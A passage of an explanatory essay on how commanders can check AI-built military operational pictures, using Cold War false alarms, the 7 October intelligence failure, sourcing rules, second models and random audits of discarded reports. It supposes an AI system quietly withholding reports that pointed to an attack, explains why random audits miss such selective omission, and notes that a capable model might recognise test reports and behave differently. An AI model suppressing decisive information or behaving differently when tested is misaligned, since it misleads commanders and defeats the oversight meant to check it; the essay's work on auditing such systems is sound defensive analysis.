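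Petrov's reasoning would not have exposed either of the American errors, which were found using independent sensors, since 200 or 2,020 missiles is about what a real attack would look like. His reasoning worked because the malfunction produced an implausible picture, but an AI system that could predict what a commander expects might produce a plausible one. All three systems also displayed something that was not there, which gave officers a reason to check, whereas an empty display would give them none.

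### Israel's devil's advocate

In 1974, after the surprise attack of the previous year, Israeli military intelligence created a department to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, according to the magazine Al Majalla. The department is often called the devil's-advocate unit. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters from Gaza surprised Israel again, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

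According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the unit's head tried to warn of an attack in notes on 21 and 26 September, which he said went to all the military and political decision-makers. He also presented his thesis at an annual strategic assessment session and, the next day, in a debate before the head of military intelligence. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* (2024) reports that the notes predicted an attack would come soon, that senior officials ignored them, and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people.

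His warnings therefore reached the decision-makers, at least by his own account, but they could read them, disagree and do nothing. Suppose a dissenting unit spots half of all wrong assessments and leaders act on one in 20 of its correct warnings, so that it prevents one failure in 40. With a larger staff that spotted every wrong assessment, the unit would still prevent only one in 20. If leaders instead acted on half of the original unit's correct warnings, it would prevent one in four.

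Leaders also have a reason to discount people whose job is to disagree. Suppose a unit with that job predicts an attack before 90 percent of real attacks, but also in 60 percent of quiet periods. Its warning should then raise a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 5 percent to only about 7 percent. The unit would be more persuasive if it supplied the intercepts or photographs behind its view, because leaders could judge these for themselves.

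A headquarters could also decide in advance what a formal dissent triggers. It might require the head of intelligence to reply in writing within a day, or let the unit order one reconnaissance flight without seeking approval. The flights would give leaders new evidence rather than another opinion, though false warnings would use up some of them.

Junior staff found it even harder to get warnings to the decision-makers. According to Lawfare, analysts in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, said they had flagged a report that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages and that senior officers had ignored them. IDA, a US defence research institute, found that many junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm.

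Information also failed to pass between branches of the military. JNS's *IDF embroiled in investigating itself in the wake of Oct. 7* describes how, on the night of the attack, an air force intelligence officer noticed and reported unusual activity among Hamas's drone forces. Military intelligence knew that Hamas's strike force had activated Israeli SIM cards, but did not tell the air force. At about 4.45 am, the air force received orders to move two helicopters south by 8 am, but the attack began at about 6.30.

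A committee appointed by the army chief later found that army units had already held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence", according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. More data would not have helped unless someone had acted on it.

### Access to the original data

In 1980, duty officers could compare NORAD's analysis with data that came directly from some of the sensors and appeared on a separate display. If officers had similar access to the data behind a common operational picture, they could open the photograph behind a "launcher" symbol and see that the object was a fuel truck. A recent photograph of the site at Minab might have shown a school there.

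Pfaff points out that an operator can check a classifier by comparing its label with the sensor data. There is often nothing to compare a plan or a forecast of the enemy's intentions with. Links to the original data let commanders spot wrong labels and old information, but not omissions.

The main constraint on checking the picture is time. If a map has 300 symbols and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes ten hours. But a decision may depend on only five of them, which an officer can check in ten minutes.

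### Sourcing standards and labels

Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The directive also assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent).

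By these numbers, each of the three people in the example of the suspected minelayer could correctly have written "likely", even though the 34 percent chance that all three were right counts as "unlikely". A commander could have noticed this only if each person had passed on their estimate along with their conclusion.

Sourcing rules can also reveal that three reports have the same origin, though following them takes analysts time and uses scarce space in a one-page brief. The directive requires analysts to use all available sources, but a reader cannot tell what information the writer never received. The directive was already in force in 2015, when analysts at Central Command complained that superiors were changing their reports. It covers only intelligence analysis, so it does not apply to the picture's information on friendly forces, which operations staff supply.

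Labelling machine-made products takes almost no effort once software writes the labels. Vice Admiral Whitworth suggested that his agency was the first of 18 US intelligence organisations to use them routinely, Breaking Defense reported. Labels are most useful while machine-made products are rare, because readers can give those products extra attention. If 380 of 400 products carry the label, a commander with time to check ten learns little about which ones to choose.

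### A second picture

A second picture, built by a separate model from separate data, can reveal what the first one omits. It helps most when that model has its own access to the evidence, as is true of a rival informant in the convoy model.

Both nuclear powers adopted a version of this remedy. After the second false alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. The switch left NORAD without some of its displays for assessing an attack in detail, according to the US Department of Defense. Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

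A second model is much cheaper than a second set of sensors. Suppose the first model shows the staff 50 of 400 reports, a second model selects its own 50, and 35 reports appear in both selections. The staff then have 15 more reports to read, which might take a quarter of an hour. Because the second model selected these 15, they are a better place to look for omissions than the other 335 reports the first model discarded.

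Comparing two models that use the same data can expose a bad ranking, but only other sensors or human observers can expose a missed detection. A force that cannot afford a second set of sensors everywhere could use one just to check the few warnings that matter most, such as signs of an invasion.

### Auditing what the software discarded

Staff can also look for omissions by checking discarded items at random. If a share p of the discarded items was wrongly suppressed, the chance that n checks include at least one such item is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

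| Random checks | If 1 item in 100 is suppressed | If 1 item in 10,000 is suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 30,000 | virtually 100% | 95% |

The table assumes that auditors recognise every suppressed item they read. If one item in 100 is suppressed and auditors recognise only half of those they read, their chance of finding at least one in 100 checks falls from 63 percent to 39 percent.

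Random audits are good at finding frequent errors but poor at finding selective omission. If a model undervalues every report about field hospitals, a modest sample should find some of its many mistakes. The same sample is much less likely to catch a model that suppresses only the few reports that would change a decision.

In the hypothetical border crisis, the AI system showed the staff 50 of 400 reports a day and withheld 12 that pointed to an attack. At that rate it would withhold about 128,000 reports a year, and the 12 would be about one in 10,600 of them. An auditor who checked 100 of the year's withheld reports at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding any of the 12.

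The auditor would do far better to check the first day of the build-up, when the system discarded 350 reports, including the 12. Twenty random checks of that day's discards would find at least one of the 12 about 51 percent of the time. If the decisive evidence were a single report, they would find it only 6 percent of the time. A search for "bridging equipment", "fuel" and "hospital" could find all 12, unless the reports used other words.

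A targeted check has to start from something outside the picture. The commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) can supply search terms, and an ally's warning or a threatening speech can suggest which day or region to examine. After a surprise, staff can search the discarded reports for any that should have warned them, then look for similar reports elsewhere.

Staff can also insert test reports whose importance they know. If 45 of 50 test warnings reach the top of the list, the system misses roughly 10 percent of warnings like those. Staff would have to remove the test reports before the commander saw them. A capable model might recognise a test and behave differently, as the UK AI Security Institute thought GPT-6 Astra may have done.

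No one can audit what the software leaves out of the picture if the headquarters deletes the rejected reports. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends that units routinely log and keep data on how they use decision-support systems and how well these work. To support an audit of omissions, the log would have to include the rejected reports as well as the final display.

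### Checking with fewer people and less time

Most of these checks need people, and armed forces adopt AI partly so that they need fewer staff. In the US Army exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000. If everyone read 100 original reports a day, the larger group would read 200,000 and the smaller one 2,000. If one report in 10,000 were of a particular type, the larger group would see that type 20 times a day on average, and the smaller group once every five days.

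The real difference is probably smaller, because many of the 2,000 will have had other work. But the smaller cell also has fewer people to do audits. At one minute per check, the 30,000 checks in the table would take 500 hours, or 15 minutes per person for 2,000 people and 25 hours per person for 20.

A commander could assign some of the staff freed by the system to check its picture. A cell of 40, with 20 people running the system and 20 testing its picture, would still be 98 percent smaller than the original.

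Organisations under pressure may not accept this trade-off. Probasco and colleagues warn that AI can lead organisations to expect commanders to "do more with less". They cite reports that the Israeli military extensively oversaw its targeting systems before October 2023, but afterwards stopped reviewing the results one by one. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports that Roni Numa, a reserve general who investigated the failures of 7 October, blamed reliance on technology for the intelligence failure.

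Some checks have to be ready before a crisis. Officers could quickly reject the November 1979 alarm because the sensors were already connected to their displays. The captain of the *Vincennes* had no time for an audit, but a better altitude display could have helped him.

### What current rules require

Directive 203 requires intelligence agencies to review their own products against its standards, but target vetting, which can test the intelligence behind a planned strike, is optional. The tools that Palantir built to re-examine targets after the Minab strike may catch old data, but Palantir also makes the system they check.

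Under the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI, its organisations should document harms from AI systems. In 2024, Probasco and colleagues reported that the Pentagon's digital and AI office was still developing a process for doing so. They recommended that commanders also test and qualify operators, keep reassessing whether units can use the systems properly, and appoint an AI safety officer in each unit. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already had a programme to train and certify users.

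Fewer rules cover discarded information. The 2008 US rules urged caution in deleting tracks, but this protected only objects already on the map, not radar echoes that an operator or software had dismissed as clutter.
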